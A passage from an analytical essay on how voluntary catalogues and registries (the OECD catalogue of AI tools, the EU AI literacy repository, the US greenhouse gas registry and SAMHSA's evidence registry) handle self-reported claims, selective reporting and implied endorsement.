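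Kaye and Dixon suggested that catalogues should also record where a tool is suitable, how valid and reliable it is, and who paid for it. Dixon told VentureBeat that the OECD had "already indicated a willingness to work with us", and thought meaningful improvements were possible within six months. Almost three years later, the OECD's listing still showed no grades and had the disclaimer at the bottom. The summaries had become more careful, which helps readers understand what a tool is for, but not whether it works.

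### How vendors use a listing

A disclaimer on the OECD's website does little to inform customers who read only the vendor's website. Holistic AI, which sells AI audits and governance software, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its products into the catalogue and listed them as "approved tools". The company described one of them, a service that audits hiring systems for bias under a New York City law, as "fully independent and impartial", and ended the announcement by inviting readers to get a demo.

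"Accepted" is accurate, but "approved" suggests that the OECD judged the products to be good. The OECD explicitly says that listing a tool is not an endorsement or a recommendation. This is only one company, and others may be more careful, but the temptation to present a listing as approval is obvious. An international organisation's name helps to sell a product, and submitting an entry is much cheaper than paying for an independent evaluation.

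How much a listing should reassure a buyer depends on how many bad products the catalogue turns away. Suppose half of all bias checkers are good, and the catalogue lists 95 per cent of the good ones that apply and 90 per cent of the bad ones. A listed product then has about a 51 per cent chance of being good, hardly better than the 50 per cent chance before it was listed. If the catalogue listed only 5 per cent of the bad ones, the chance would be 95 per cent. A listing becomes valuable when the people running the catalogue reject products that don't work, which requires them to test the products or read somebody else's tests.

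Some entries are hard to distinguish from product announcements. In June 2026 the OECD listed Amazon Nova Premier, an AI model rather than a tool for making models safer, in its catalogue of trustworthy AI. According to the summary, the model "was evaluated under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework" for risks such as help with weapons of mass destruction. It was listed because of this evaluation under Amazon's own rules, but the summary doesn't give the result.

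Kaye and Dixon describe a British government collection of AI assurance techniques that is similar to the OECD's catalogue. Officials developed it with the trade association techUK, and it includes products that techUK's members sell. The OECD and the government both have a reasonable motive, since buyers in a new market need somewhere to find sellers. The government also states that inclusion is not an endorsement, but this disclaimer protects the publisher more than the buyer.

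### The European repository of AI literacy practices

The European Commission had a more specific reason to collect practices. As it stood in February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. Many companies wanted to know what this meant in practice. Two days after the duty took effect, the Commission published its *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025). The examples came from organisations that had joined the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for preparing early for the new law.

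The Commission stated more clearly than the OECD that publishing the practices did not imply "either endorsement or evaluation in any way". A company that copied one of them could not presume that it was complying with Article 4. This is sensible, because a course that suits a bank may be useless in a hospital, and a regulator that approved it in advance would find it harder to object later. Companies get only a list of ideas, but many of them needed one.

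The European Commission updated its collection of AI literacy practices in April 2025 and had relaunched it as a searchable website by November. The Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices* reports more than 40 examples, including formal training, workshops and teaching between colleagues. Visitors can filter them by criteria such as type of organisation or practice. The growth shows that organisations are willing to describe their training, but not that their staff make fewer mistakes.

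An analysis accompanying the repository suggests that organisations with more mature AI governance tend to have more structured training, according to a reader who commented on the Commission's page in July 2026. The reader wondered whether training helps organisations adopt AI responsibly, or whether organisations that are already good at AI simply train their staff more. It isn't possible to tell which from the repository.

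Training is one of the easier practices to test properly. A company with 200 employees to train could choose 100 at random to take the course first, then give all 200 the same AI-written documents containing planted errors. If the trained group caught 60 per cent of the errors and the others caught 45 per cent, the course probably helped, at least with that task and in the short term. This would cost little more than the training itself, because the company has to train everyone eventually.

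### The Trusted AI Commons

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of international meetings on AI. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed the summit's declaration. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, including the United States and China, as well as the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund.

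These governments "recognize the development of the voluntary and non-binding Trusted AI Commons", which they describe as a platform for technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices. Recognising a platform is a weaker commitment than joining or funding it. A smaller group endorsed a separate framework for how the Commons would work. Varsha Radhakrishnan of CPPR, an Indian think tank, counts 22 countries and UNICEF in this group, which includes Brazil, France, Japan, Nigeria and the UK but not the United States.

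According to Radhakrishnan, India would host a small secretariat, an informal steering group would meet twice a year, and volunteers would contribute the material. Countries could take whatever suited them, including tests for AI systems, methods for finding weaknesses and techniques for reducing bias. The framework imposes no requirements and creates no liability.

By early December 2026 there was little public sign of a working platform for the Commons, although one may exist that has attracted little attention. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists the framework among the summit's results. The OECD, Mozilla, the UK's AI Security Institute and others invited people to submit open-source tools by 31 March 2026, and planned to feature selected tools in the OECD catalogue and use the submissions to shape the "forthcoming" Commons.

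If the Commons does draw on those submissions, the same tool could appear in two international collections. A second listing based on the same submission would add no evidence that the tool works, though a buyer might find it reassuring. The invitation to submit tools didn't explain how the organisers would choose among them, so it's hard to know whether the selection involves any test.

The case for the Commons rests mainly on its use in countries with few AI specialists. Radhakrishnan gives the example of Nigeria or Tanzania using shared benchmarks to check the fairness of an AI system that the government wants to buy. This would be a gain if officials would otherwise run no checks. But these countries also most need the catalogue to include grades. A ministry with no data scientists has to rely on the list, because it cannot discover for itself that a bias checker misses the hospital example.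 The tool may also work less well there than where its developers tested it. Kaye and Dixon note a warning in a Singaporean catalogue of evaluation methods that techniques for testing language models tend to be Western-centric.

Basu (2026), in *What India’s Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*, argues that any repository that advertises the benefits of a practice should present the challenges and criticisms just as openly. The organisers could do this without testing anything, for example by linking to published criticism of the four-fifths rule beneath every tool that uses it. This would be a large improvement for very little money, though contributors might object to seeing their critics on the same page.

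### When governments say they have evaluated something

Adding a question to the form about whether anyone has evaluated a practice may not be enough. The OECD already records this in a catalogue of governments' AI policies, which it keeps alongside its list of tools. National officials supply the descriptions, and Susan Aaronson checked them for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. According to the *Executive Summary* of her study, 61 countries and the European Union had listed 814 initiatives as of August 2022, such as strategies, research grants and advisory bodies. Four were duplicates and about 30 were blank, which left 780.

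Governments claimed to have evaluated 48 of them. Aaronson followed up each claim.

| What Aaronson found | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| An evaluation | 4 |
| An "evaluation" with no method, which she counted as still in progress | 3 |
| No link to any evaluation | 27 |
| A report that was not an evaluation | 8 |
| A link to an error page | 3 |
| A link to a government website without the evaluation | 2 |
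| A document she could not translate | 1 |

She judged the four evaluations useful and credible, though not completely independent. She found no public evidence that the OECD had used them to work out which policies were best, but noted that officials might have discussed them in private.

OECD staff replied that governments had launched most of the initiatives in 2019 and 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them. They also said they encourage countries to evaluate their initiatives and to plan what data to collect. Aaronson answered that some of the programmes were decades old. The OECD's point is fair for the newer programmes and helps explain why governments claimed so few evaluations, but it doesn't explain why most of those claims didn't lead to an actual evaluation.

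Governments reported 48 evaluations, but readers could have found only four to learn from. Some of the 27 evaluations without links may exist, so four is a minimum. Even if all 48 exist, governments had evaluated only about 6 per cent of the 780 initiatives. Aaronson's study covers policies, not technical tools, and the entries may have improved since 2022.

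## The US voluntary greenhouse gas registry

Aaronson could check governments' claims to have evaluated their policies by looking for the evaluations. Claims to have reduced harm are usually much harder to check. From the mid-1990s, many American electric utilities reported cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions to a voluntary government registry. They also had to tell a regulator how much fuel they burned, which is enough to calculate most of their emissions. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared the two sets of figures and found that the utilities in the registry, taken together, had reported reductions while their emissions rose.

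### What companies could report

Congress ordered the registry in section 1605(b) of the Energy Policy Act of 1992. The law let companies use their entries "to demonstrate achieved reductions of greenhouse gases" (quoted in the Department of Energy's 2006 revision of the rules).

The department's original 1994 guidelines left most choices to the companies. A company decided which greenhouse gases to report and whether to cover all its operations or a single project. It also chose the baseline, which could be a past level of emissions or its own estimate of what it would otherwise have emitted. It could report a fall in total emissions or in emissions per unit of output, and could include energy saved by its customers or carbon absorbed by trees. The law also let companies report reductions from closing a plant or obeying a regulation.

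The department later described these guidelines as "intentionally flexible to encourage the broadest possible participation". By the 2004 reporting year, 417 organisations had reported, including manufacturers, coal mine operators and landfill operators as well as utilities.

*Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (Kim and Lyon, 2014) describes several reasons for companies to take part. They could get good publicity and better relations with regulators. Consultants advised in 1993 that voluntary efforts might delay regulation. If regulation came anyway, companies could ask for credit for the cuts they had already recorded. None of these benefits depended on total emissions going down.

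The environmental group NRDC found that companies in the Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme for the electricity industry in the same decade, attributed 10 per cent of their reported emissions reductions to "routine maintenance" at fossil fuel plants. They also counted energy-saving schemes that their customers had paid for and that had started well before the programme. This work may have lowered emissions, but the companies would have done most of it anyway. Meanwhile, the industry's carbon dioxide emissions rose by 20 per cent between 1990 and 1999.

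### A true report from a company with rising emissions

Suppose a utility emits 20 million tons of carbon dioxide in 1990 and generates 20 million megawatt-hours of electricity. By 1998 it has converted an old coal unit to gas, which cuts emissions by 1 million tons a year. But its customers use more electricity, so it runs its other plants harder, and they emit 3 million tons more than in 1990. The utility now emits 22 million tons and generates 24 million megawatt-hours. It could describe this change in at least four ways.

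| What the utility measures | Change |
|---|---|
| Total emissions, compared with 1990 | Up 2 million tons |
| Emissions from the converted coal unit | Down 1 million tons |
| Total emissions, compared with generating the same electricity at the 1990 rate | Down 2 million tons |
| Emissions per megawatt-hour | Down 8 per cent |

All four are accurate, and the 1994 guidelines allowed any of them. A reader who sees only the coal unit will probably think the utility is polluting less than it used to.

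The three flattering measures are defensible. If customers would have bought the extra electricity from somebody anyway, the conversion did keep about 1 million tons out of the air. The comparison with the 1990 rate is an attempt to estimate what emissions would have been otherwise. But the utility makes that estimate itself, and can look at all four results before choosing which to report. A utility that had lost customers and let its plants get dirtier could report the fall in its total emissions. Checking an entry's accuracy will not catch this kind of selective reporting within it.

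AI companies have the same choices. A company could truthfully report that a new filter halved the success rate of attacks on its chatbot, even if misuse of its products doubled that year because it had gained many users.

### Checking the reports against the fuel

Kim and Lyon determined the utilities' actual emissions using a form that utilities file with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. A company officer and an independent accountant must both certify the form as true, and the officer and the company can face significant penalties if it is wrong. The voluntary registry had none of these safeguards.

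Kim and Lyon describe the calculation in their 2014 study. Each fuel contains a known amount of carbon per unit of heat. Coal that produces 100 trillion British thermal units of heat contains about 2.6 million metric tons of carbon. Multiplying by 3.7, roughly the ratio of carbon dioxide's weight to the weight of the carbon in it, gives 9.6 million tons of carbon dioxide. Producing the same heat from natural gas emits 5.4 million tons. Utilities had no workable way to capture carbon at the time, so the carbon in the fuel they burned went into the air.

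The 2011 study starts with a mathematical model in which each company decides how much to cut its emissions and what to disclose, given the costs and the politics. Kim and Lyon then examined data on utilities and found that those in the registry increased their total emissions over time while reporting reductions, whereas those that stayed out decreased theirs. Participation in the registry was therefore a misleading sign of which utilities were cutting emissions.

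An earlier version of the study already showed the gap, according to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007). Of the 550 reports in that version, 323 came from companies whose emissions had risen. Lyon said at the time that "the problem is not that companies are lying" and blamed "lax and inconsistent reporting rules".

Nobody could repeat this exercise with the Hiroshima reports, because there is no audited public record of how much harm each company's models cause.

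### Did joining make any difference?

The contrast between the two groups of utilities doesn't show that the registry made anyone pollute more, or even that it failed to make them pollute less. The companies that joined tended to be large and to face strong regulatory pressure. Kim and Lyon acknowledge in the later study that those that stayed out were more likely to be shrinking. A utility that sells less electricity burns less fuel, even if it makes no effort to cut emissions. If growing companies joined, perhaps because they needed permits for new plants and wanted regulators' goodwill, the participants' emissions would have risen faster even if the registry had encouraged every one of them to cut.

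Kim and Lyon also estimated how taking part affected *carbon intensity* (emissions relative to output), which is a fairer comparison because a company can double in size without changing its carbon intensity. They found no significant effect. This is probably the study's most useful result for anyone designing a catalogue, because it concerns the registry's effect on companies' behaviour and not just the quality of their reports.

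The registry may still have had a small effect. "No significant effect" means that the researchers could not distinguish any effect from chance. Companies chose whether to join, so the estimate also depends on how well the researchers adjusted for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. The registry would look better than it was if a company joined because it expected trouble with regulators and might have cut its emissions anyway, and worse if a company joined to distract attention from a new coal plant.

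Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, found the same problem in two other voluntary emissions programmes. They wrote in *Climate Change* (2006) that it would be hard to attribute reductions to either programme, because nobody knows what participants would have emitted without it. Higher energy prices or changes in the business could also have lowered emissions. In one programme, 60 of the 74 participants had also joined other voluntary programmes, so even a real reduction could have had several causes.

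It is also less clear what kinds of companies joined the registry than the 2011 study suggests. In that study, Kim and Lyon found that pressure from environmental groups made companies less likely to take part, and suggested that these groups saw the programme as greenwash, a way for companies to look greener than they are. In the 2007 version of the study, participants were more likely to be in states with many members of environmental groups. The result changed direction as they revised their analysis, so it is probably weak evidence. The main finding, that participants' emissions rose while non-participants' fell, was the same in both versions.

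### Some companies were too modest

Kim and Lyon's 2014 study suggests that simply discounting whatever a company reports about itself is too simple an approach. They compared the reported and actual reductions of 54 utilities that had taken part between 1995 and 2003, using 396 yearly observations in all. They counted only direct reductions, meaning those from the company's own plants.

Kim and Lyon measure the gap as (R − A) / R, where R is the reported reduction and A is the actual reduction. A company that reports a cut of 100,000 tons has a gap of 20 per cent if it achieves 80,000 and minus 20 per cent if it achieves 120,000. The average gap was 2.5 per cent and the median was 5.5 per cent. Many companies were close to zero, many overstated their reductions, and many others understated them, which Kim and Lyon call "brownwash". The standard deviation was 54 percentage points, so there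 were some large errors in both directions despite the small average.

Kim and Lyon argue that some companies understated their reductions because shareholders may regard environmental spending as a waste of their money. Consistent with this, utilities were more likely to understate their reductions in states that had deregulated electricity, where companies had lost the regulator's guarantee of a fair return and depended more on investors. Growing utilities, which needed permits and the goodwill of officials, were more likely to exaggerate their reductions. The link between growth and exaggeration was about a third as strong in a state with an average number of members of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, as it would be in a state with none. Outside scrutiny seems to have kept companies more honest, though states with many Sierra Club members may differ in other ways.

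These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Under the formula, a company that reports any reduction while its emissions rise has a gap of more than 100 per cent. With an average gap of 2.5 per cent and a standard deviation of 54 percentage points, at most 23 per cent of the observations could be that high. Yet emissions had gone up in 59 per cent of the reports in the 2007 version. The difference may arise because the studies measured changes from different starting years, or because a few very large utilities could dominate a total while barely affecting an average across companies. The safest reading is that the registry's totals were badly misleading but a typical participant may not have exaggerated by much.

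This matters for AI catalogues because readers can't correct for exaggeration by discounting every self-report by the same amount. An AI company that wants to reassure a regulator may overstate its safeguards, while one whose investors worry about slow releases may say little about how much testing it does. Their reports would look much the same to a reader.

### Stricter rules, and a plan to drop them

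In 2002 President George W. Bush told the Department of Energy to make the registry more accurate and easier to verify. The department consulted for four years, holding workshops around the country and receiving more than 300 written comments on one draft. The final rules took effect in June 2006.

The new rules distinguished between *reporting* a reduction and *registering* one. Any participant could still report reductions with much of the old flexibility. But a large emitter that wanted to register reductions had to provide emissions data for the whole organisation, use methods of a minimum quality, and show that the organisation as a whole had achieved a reduction. Small emitters got simpler procedures. Some commenters argued that all participants should get the same recognition. The Department of Energy refused because equal recognition would give large emitters much less reason to pay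 for better data.

This is a clever compromise for a voluntary scheme. It lets organisations that can't or won't do much work take part, and gives the others a way to show that they have done more. But the invented utility might still have been able to register a reduction. It would have had to report on all its plants, but the rules included methods based on emissions intensity, and its emissions per megawatt-hour had fallen by 8 per cent. The president's own climate goal, as GAO notes, was an 18 per cent cut in emissions per dollar of economic output over ten years. The country could meet that goal while its total emissions rose.

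It isn't clear that whole-company reporting would have solved the problem either. Kim and Lyon found no significant link between how much utilities exaggerated and whether they reported by project or for the whole company, though with only 54 companies they could easily have missed a link.

The department required participants to certify that their reports were accurate, but it only encouraged them to hire an independent verifier. As an incentive, it let organisations with verified reports file less detail. It could not require anyone to take part, because the law had made the programme voluntary. The department expected to apply the new, stricter rules to reports from 2007. According to Kim and Lyon, the government suspended the programme from 2011 after budget cuts, which left about four years to test those rules.

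In May 2025 the Department of Energy proposed removing many of the registry's rules. The proposal (Federal Register, 2025) would remove the reporting requirements, the certification statement, the encouragement of independent verification and the department's own review of reports for "completeness, internal consistency, arithmetic accuracy and plausibility". It would keep the procedures for calculating and submitting emissions, so organisations could still report their figures, but nobody would have to certify them or check them for errors.

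The proposal attracted 13 comments, and the department has probably not finalised it. In June 2026 the Federal Register still listed it as a proposal, and the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still includes the certification and record-keeping requirements.

### When companies had to disclose

In 2010 the United States also began to require emissions reports. Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, any facility that emits at least 25,000 metric tons a year must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which checks the data and publishes them on a searchable website. About 8,000 facilities report, and together they produce around half of the country's greenhouse gas emissions, but the program doesn't require them to emit less.

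*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) uses the reporting threshold to test whether disclosure changes behaviour. The study used *difference-in-differences*: it measured the change at power plants that had to report after the programme began, then subtracted the change at plants that did not. The main sample had 16,075 yearly observations of plants burning coal, oil or gas between 2004 and 2018. The government had collected emissions data from both groups throughout, so the study did not have to rely on what companies chose to disclose.

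The researchers found that plants subject to the programme reduced their emission rates by 7 per cent relative to other plants. The reduction was 10 per cent for plants owned by publicly traded companies, which fits the idea that shareholders were paying attention. But when companies owned plants on both sides of the reporting threshold, emission rates rose by between 25 and 56 per cent at their plants below it, which did not have to report.

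This leakage may add fewer tons than the large plants save. If electricity output stays the same, a plant that emits 1 million tons saves 70,000 by cutting its rate by 7 per cent, while a plant that emits 20,000 tons adds 10,000 by raising its rate by half. But the leakage makes the main result harder to interpret. The plants that got dirtier are in the comparison group, so some of the 7 per cent gap may come from small plants getting worse rather than large ones getting better.

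The method also assumes that large and small plants would have followed the same trend without the programme. Natural gas became much cheaper in the United States around that time, which gave owners of large coal plants a reason to switch that was unrelated to disclosure. Yang and colleagues adjusted for county and year, but this would not fully remove the effect of a nationwide change that affected large plants more than small ones.

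Studies of other industries and measures have mixed results. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (2023) reports that industrial facilities cut their emissions by 7.9 per cent after the EPA disclosed the data. In *Under Pressure*, Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues (2022) found that companies under the programme lowered their carbon intensity but not their absolute emissions.

The evidence suggests that compulsory disclosure works and voluntary disclosure doesn't, but the two programmes differed in much more than compulsion. The EPA used standard methods, checked the data and made it easy to compare one plant with another. Much of the information about power plants was already public before 2010, though it took patience to find. If the estimate of 7 per cent is right, most of the effect came from making public information easier to see and compare. The study of industrial facilities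 supports this. Companies seem to have used the published data to compare themselves with their peers, and measuring emissions without publishing them did not appear to reduce them.

A voluntary catalogue could copy some of these features, such as standard measures and a searchable database. It can't easily copy the rule that every large plant must report, including those with bad figures. Even under that rule, companies could move pollution to where they didn't have to disclose it. Muller (2024), in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*, recommends that such rules cover as many facilities as possible. A scheme that asked AI companies for incident rates only on their most powerful models would have the same problem, since companies could move their riskiest customers to smaller models.

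## The US registry of mental health and addiction programmes

The greenhouse gas registry published whatever companies sent, without grading it. The National Registry of Evidence-based Programs and Practices (NREPP) also relied largely on voluntary submissions, but expert reviewers graded the evidence. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the US federal agency for addiction and mental health, started the registry in 1997 and closed it in 2018. By then it covered 479 programmes, on subjects from parenting to training suicide hotline staff.

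### How a programme got in

The registry began as a list of programmes to prevent drug use. Reviewers examined more than 1,100 of them and labelled over 150 as "Model", "Effective" or "Promising", according to a history in the Federal Register (2006). SAMHSA then redesigned the registry, extended it to mental health and addiction treatment, and relaunched it in 2007.

SAMHSA's *National Registry of Evidence-Based Programs and Practices* (2011) sets out the entry rules at the time. A programme needed at least one randomised trial or quasi-experiment, with results in a journal or a detailed evaluation report. It also needed manuals and training materials that the public could use. It had to have produced at least one *statistically significant* benefit, meaning a result that would occur no more than 5 per cent of the time if the programme had no effect.

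The applicant, usually the researcher who had studied the programme, listed the significant outcomes and supplied the studies that showed them. SAMHSA allowed applicants to send other research, but did not require them to send studies that had found no effect. Applicants also approved the final summary. If they refused to let SAMHSA publish it, SAMHSA posted a notice of the refusal.

Reviewers then scored the research from 0 to 4 on six criteria: whether the measurements were reliable, whether they measured the right thing, whether staff delivered the programme as designed, how the researchers handled missing data and dropouts, whether something else could explain the result, and whether the statistical analysis was appropriate. Each outcome got its own score, since there might be good evidence that a programme reduces drinking but poor evidence that it improves school grades.

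SAMHSA averaged the six scores, which could hide a serious flaw. A study with a 4 on five criteria and a 0 for other explanations would average 3.3, even though the 0 meant that something else was as likely as the programme to have caused the result. SAMHSA planned to publish the separate scores too, so readers could have spotted the problem. The average also did not measure how much the programme helped, so a well-run study of a tiny benefit could score higher than a messier study of a large one.

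### The 2015 rules

SAMHSA changed much of this in a second notice with the same title (2015).

| | Rules in 2011 | Rules from 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Result needed to enter | At least one significant benefit | None, but a study with a comparison group had to have measured a relevant outcome |
| Who found the studies | The applicant | The applicant and the registry's staff, who searched the literature |
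| Which outcomes reviewers saw | Significant ones that the applicant listed | All that met set screening rules, including bad results |
| What readers saw | Scores from 0 to 4 | A rating for each outcome, such as "Effective" |
| Whether the applicant could block publication | Yes, but SAMHSA would say so | No |

These changes stopped developers from submitting only the one outcome in ten that had improved, which was the most obvious form of selective reporting.

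The new ratings also reflected how much a programme helped. Staff calculated an effect size for each result and a *confidence interval*, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. According to SAMHSA's *Review Process*, an "Effective" rating required strong evidence of a favourable effect and a clear account of how the programme was meant to work. "Promising" required sufficient evidence of a favourable effect, and "Inconclusive" meant that the research was too limited to judge.

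The remaining rating, "Ineffective", covered effects that were trivial, possibly harmful or too uncertain to judge. A school choosing a programme would want to know which of these applied, because a programme that hurts children is worse than one that only wastes money.

SAMHSA's review priorities also brought back some of the old selection. The agency promised to review bad results as well as good ones, but gave priority to programmes with positive results. If a programme's ratings were all inconclusive, the website listed its name without a profile.

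The new reviews drew on less research than the old ones. Green-Hennessy, in *Suspension of the National Registry of Evidence-Based Programs and Practices* (2018), compared the 110 programmes that reviewers had assessed under both sets of rules. The newer quality ratings drew on an average of 2.0 references, compared with 3.0 for the older ones. The newer reviews were also more likely to rely entirely on grey literature, such as reports that no journal had published (18 per cent, against 12 per cent of the older ones). About half of the outcomes in the newer reviews depended on a single measure.

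This may partly reflect stricter screening. The newer rules excluded studies more than 25 years old, and those published more than ten years before a programme's most recent eligible article. But SAMHSA had also cut the number of reviewers, and used only one for programmes it was reviewing again. Green-Hennessy found that SAMHSA warned readers not to trust the effect size for 6 per cent of the outcomes, because of weaknesses in the studies, yet rated 78 per cent of those outcomes "Promising".

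### Why developers wanted to be listed

SAMHSA repeatedly said that listing a programme was not an endorsement. In *About NREPP*, it discouraged funders from requiring grantees to use only listed programmes. During the consultation before the 2007 relaunch, the National Association for Children of Alcoholics had already complained that SAMHSA's own grants favoured listed programmes, and that states applied this preference more strictly. The association wrote that local organisations then dropped good work of their own or bought a listed programme to get the grant.

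A listing could bring in customers. SAMHSA grantees could spend their grants on listed programmes, and the website had about 30,000 visitors a month, according to *Intermediary/purveyor organizations for evidence-based interventions in the US child mental health*. *A Review of Mental Health Interventions in SAMHSA's National Registry* (Hennessy and Green-Hennessy, 2011) examined the 91 mental health programmes listed in May 2010 and found that 52 per cent had proprietary materials and training.

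Many of those visitors had neither the time nor the training to read the studies. Chinman and Acosta, writing for the research organisation RAND, compared the registry to a "Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval" for busy teachers and clinicians. Many people used it that way despite its disclaimer.

Developers used the registry in their advertising. Positive Action (2017), which sells a programme for schools, announced on its blog that the registry had completed a second review of its research. That seems fair, since customers could look up the ratings. But Green-Hennessy found three programmes that described themselves as listed on the registry about a year after reviewers had rated them "Inconclusive". SAMHSA had introduced that rating partly to stop people from treating a listing as an endorsement.

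### Gorman's count

In a 2017 paper in the *International Journal of Drug Policy*, Dennis Gorman, an epidemiologist at Texas A&M University, examined the 113 programmes that SAMHSA added to the registry between September 2015 and January 2017. The Social Innovation Research Center, an American research organisation, reports his counts.

| Evidence behind the programme | Programmes | Share |
|---|---|---|
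| One published article | 51 | 45% |
| One unpublished report | 12 | 11% |
| One online report without peer review | 4 | 4% |
| Two or more published reports | 46 | 41% |

In total, 14 per cent of programmes depended on a single report, either unpublished or online, that had not been peer reviewed. Gorman also found that many of the studies had small and unrepresentative samples, lost many of their participants, or followed people only briefly. In a passage quoted by the Children's Mental Health Network (2017), he concluded that the registry was not weeding out programmes with little or no evidence behind them.

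For 87 of the 113 programmes, or 77 per cent, someone associated with the programme wrote or co-wrote the studies or materials. (The Sunlight Foundation, in *A 'Huge Loss' or a Skewed Dataset?*, gives the figure as 87 per cent, probably by mistaking the count for a percentage.) Studies by developers tend to find larger effects than independent ones, a pattern called the *developer effect*. This doesn't make their results wrong, and a programme's developer is often the only person interested enough to test it first. Gorman wanted replications by people with no connection to the programme and detailed declarations of financial interests. He also wanted to give the most weight to studies in journals with strict standards, such as requiring preregistration.

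Gorman counted only programmes added after the rules changed, so his figures can't show that the 2015 rules caused the problem. The figures also look bad partly because the registry's claims were so ambitious. One controlled study in a journal is weak support for buying a programme for every school in a state, but it is far more evidence than a company needs to list a tool in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools.

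### SAMHSA closes the registry

SAMHSA stopped adding programmes to the registry in September 2017. About 90 programmes that reviewers had rated since then were never posted on the website, according to mental health groups quoted by the Washington Post. On 28 December SAMHSA told the contractor that it was ending the contract "for the convenience of the government", as Scientific American reported in *Trump Administration Halts Program That Evaluates Substance Abuse and Behavioral Health Therapies*. SAMHSA took the website offline the following summer.

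Elinore McCance-Katz, the psychiatrist who had recently taken charge of SAMHSA, explained the decision in a statement on 11 January 2018, which the Social Innovation Research Center reproduces in part. Her main argument was that the registry had mostly reviewed what developers submitted, which produced "a biased, self-selected series of interventions". She said it did not cover what people with serious mental illness or addiction needed, and that searches for "schizophrenia" or "medication-assisted treatment", which combines medicines with counselling, often returned few results or none. She also said that some entries relied on one old publication or a dissertation, and that users could not trust the grades. She acknowledged that she had not looked at every entry.

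She was blunter with reporters, telling them that people would die "if we leave things up on the website that don't help people". The psychologist Warren Throckmorton, who recounts the remark in *What's Next for Evidence-Based Practice at SAMHSA?* (2018), noted that she gave no example from the registry.

Green-Hennessy, a psychologist at Loyola University Maryland, replied that several of these charges were inaccurate. She counted 26 programmes relevant to opioid misuse, 16 of which involved medication. Another 35 were specifically for people with serious mental illness, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. The registry did not review medicines on their own, because the Food and Drug Administration already did that.

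She also argued that McCance-Katz had applied Gorman's criticisms of the newer reviews to the whole registry. Of the 479 programmes, only 123 had been reviewed solely under the 2015 process. The other 356 had been reviewed under the older rules, which she considered more rigorous.

Green-Hennessy was hardly neutral. She discloses that she is the widow of Kevin Hennessy, who developed the 2007 version of the registry, and that she had worked with him. Some of her figures come from her own unpublished data. But her counts of programmes are specific enough to check against an archived copy of the registry, and McCance-Katz's statement contained no comparable counts.

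### Which criticisms hold up

McCance-Katz was right that submissions had skewed the list, and some of the best evidence for this comes from the other side of the debate. Hennessy and Green-Hennessy found in 2010 that 57 per cent of the mental health programmes promoted good mental health rather than treating illness. In a reply, Green-Hennessy concedes that irregular funding forced the registry to rely on developers' submissions early on, which filled it with proprietary prevention programmes. When funding later increased, staff could start reviews themselves, and the range of programmes widened.

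The charge about opioids and schizophrenia was mostly wrong. McCance-Katz also complained about the search system, so she may well have searched for those terms and found very little. But that would be a reason to fix the search system.

McCance-Katz's complaint about thin evidence applies to many of the newer entries and some of the older ones. About one in eight of the older reviews that Green-Hennessy compared relied entirely on grey literature. But McCance-Katz went too far when she wrote that programmes submitted by developers were "by definition" not evidence-based because they came from a single person or group. A developer can run a good randomised trial, and the sensible response is to ask someone else to repeat it.

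She also pointed out that most treatment providers still did not use evidence-based practices, although the registry had been running since 1997. This doesn't show that the registry had failed, because more providers might have used poor treatments without it, and she didn't estimate how many would have.

Green-Hennessy defends the older reviews, and they may have covered more references. But under the 2011 rules a programme could enter only if it had shown a significant benefit, and its developer supplied the evidence. Three studies chosen by a developer are not obviously better evidence than two found by a neutral search. The 2015 rules were an improvement in this respect, at least on paper, even though SAMHSA seems to have carried out reviews less thoroughly under them.

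### What replaced it

In April 2018 SAMHSA opened the Evidence-Based Practices Resource Center. McCance-Katz described it to Congress in *21st Century Cures Implementation* (2018) as a collection of treatment protocols, toolkits, resource guides and clinical guidelines. Unlike the registry, it did not grade individual programmes.

Green-Hennessy found that the new collection held 138 items that April, 66 of which SAMHSA itself classed as guidelines or expert consensus. Eleven of the 44 mental health items were SAMHSA's own web pages, which called certain treatments evidence-based without citing any studies. A school comparing two prevention programmes could no longer look up how strong the evidence was for each, although a doctor treating schizophrenia probably learns more from a good guideline than from a list of rated programmes.

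In *The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA)* (2018), McCance-Katz argued that many providers could not afford the listed programmes, and that the agency should offer free or cheap training instead. Such training is a reasonable use of public money, but her argument doesn't explain why SAMHSA had to remove the old ratings. The Pew-MacArthur Results First Initiative preserved about 80 per cent of the registry's content.

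Some of the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's listings still showed the registry's ratings after the registry closed, so the center published *Overview of criteria and ratings* (2019) to explain them. The registry's staff could no longer revise a rating if a new study found that the programme did not work.

The Administration for Children and Families, in the same government department as SAMHSA, still rates programmes in mental health and other areas. It publishes the ratings in *Programs and Services Reviewed*, along with how many results were favourable, unfavourable or neither. One programme, last reviewed in March 2022, had 14 favourable results, no unfavourable ones and 36 that showed no effect. A developer who could choose which results to submit would probably have submitted the favourable ones.

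### What the reviewers never saw

Under the older rules, even perfect reviewers could have given high scores to useless programmes. Suppose 200 developers each run a careful trial of a useless programme and measure one outcome. With the usual statistical test, about five of the trials will show a significant benefit by luck, and only those five developers can apply. The reviewers may correctly give all five trials high scores, because the trials were well run. Anyone who saw all 200 results would notice that five successes is about what chance would produce, but visitors to the registry would see only five programmes with seemingly strong evidence.

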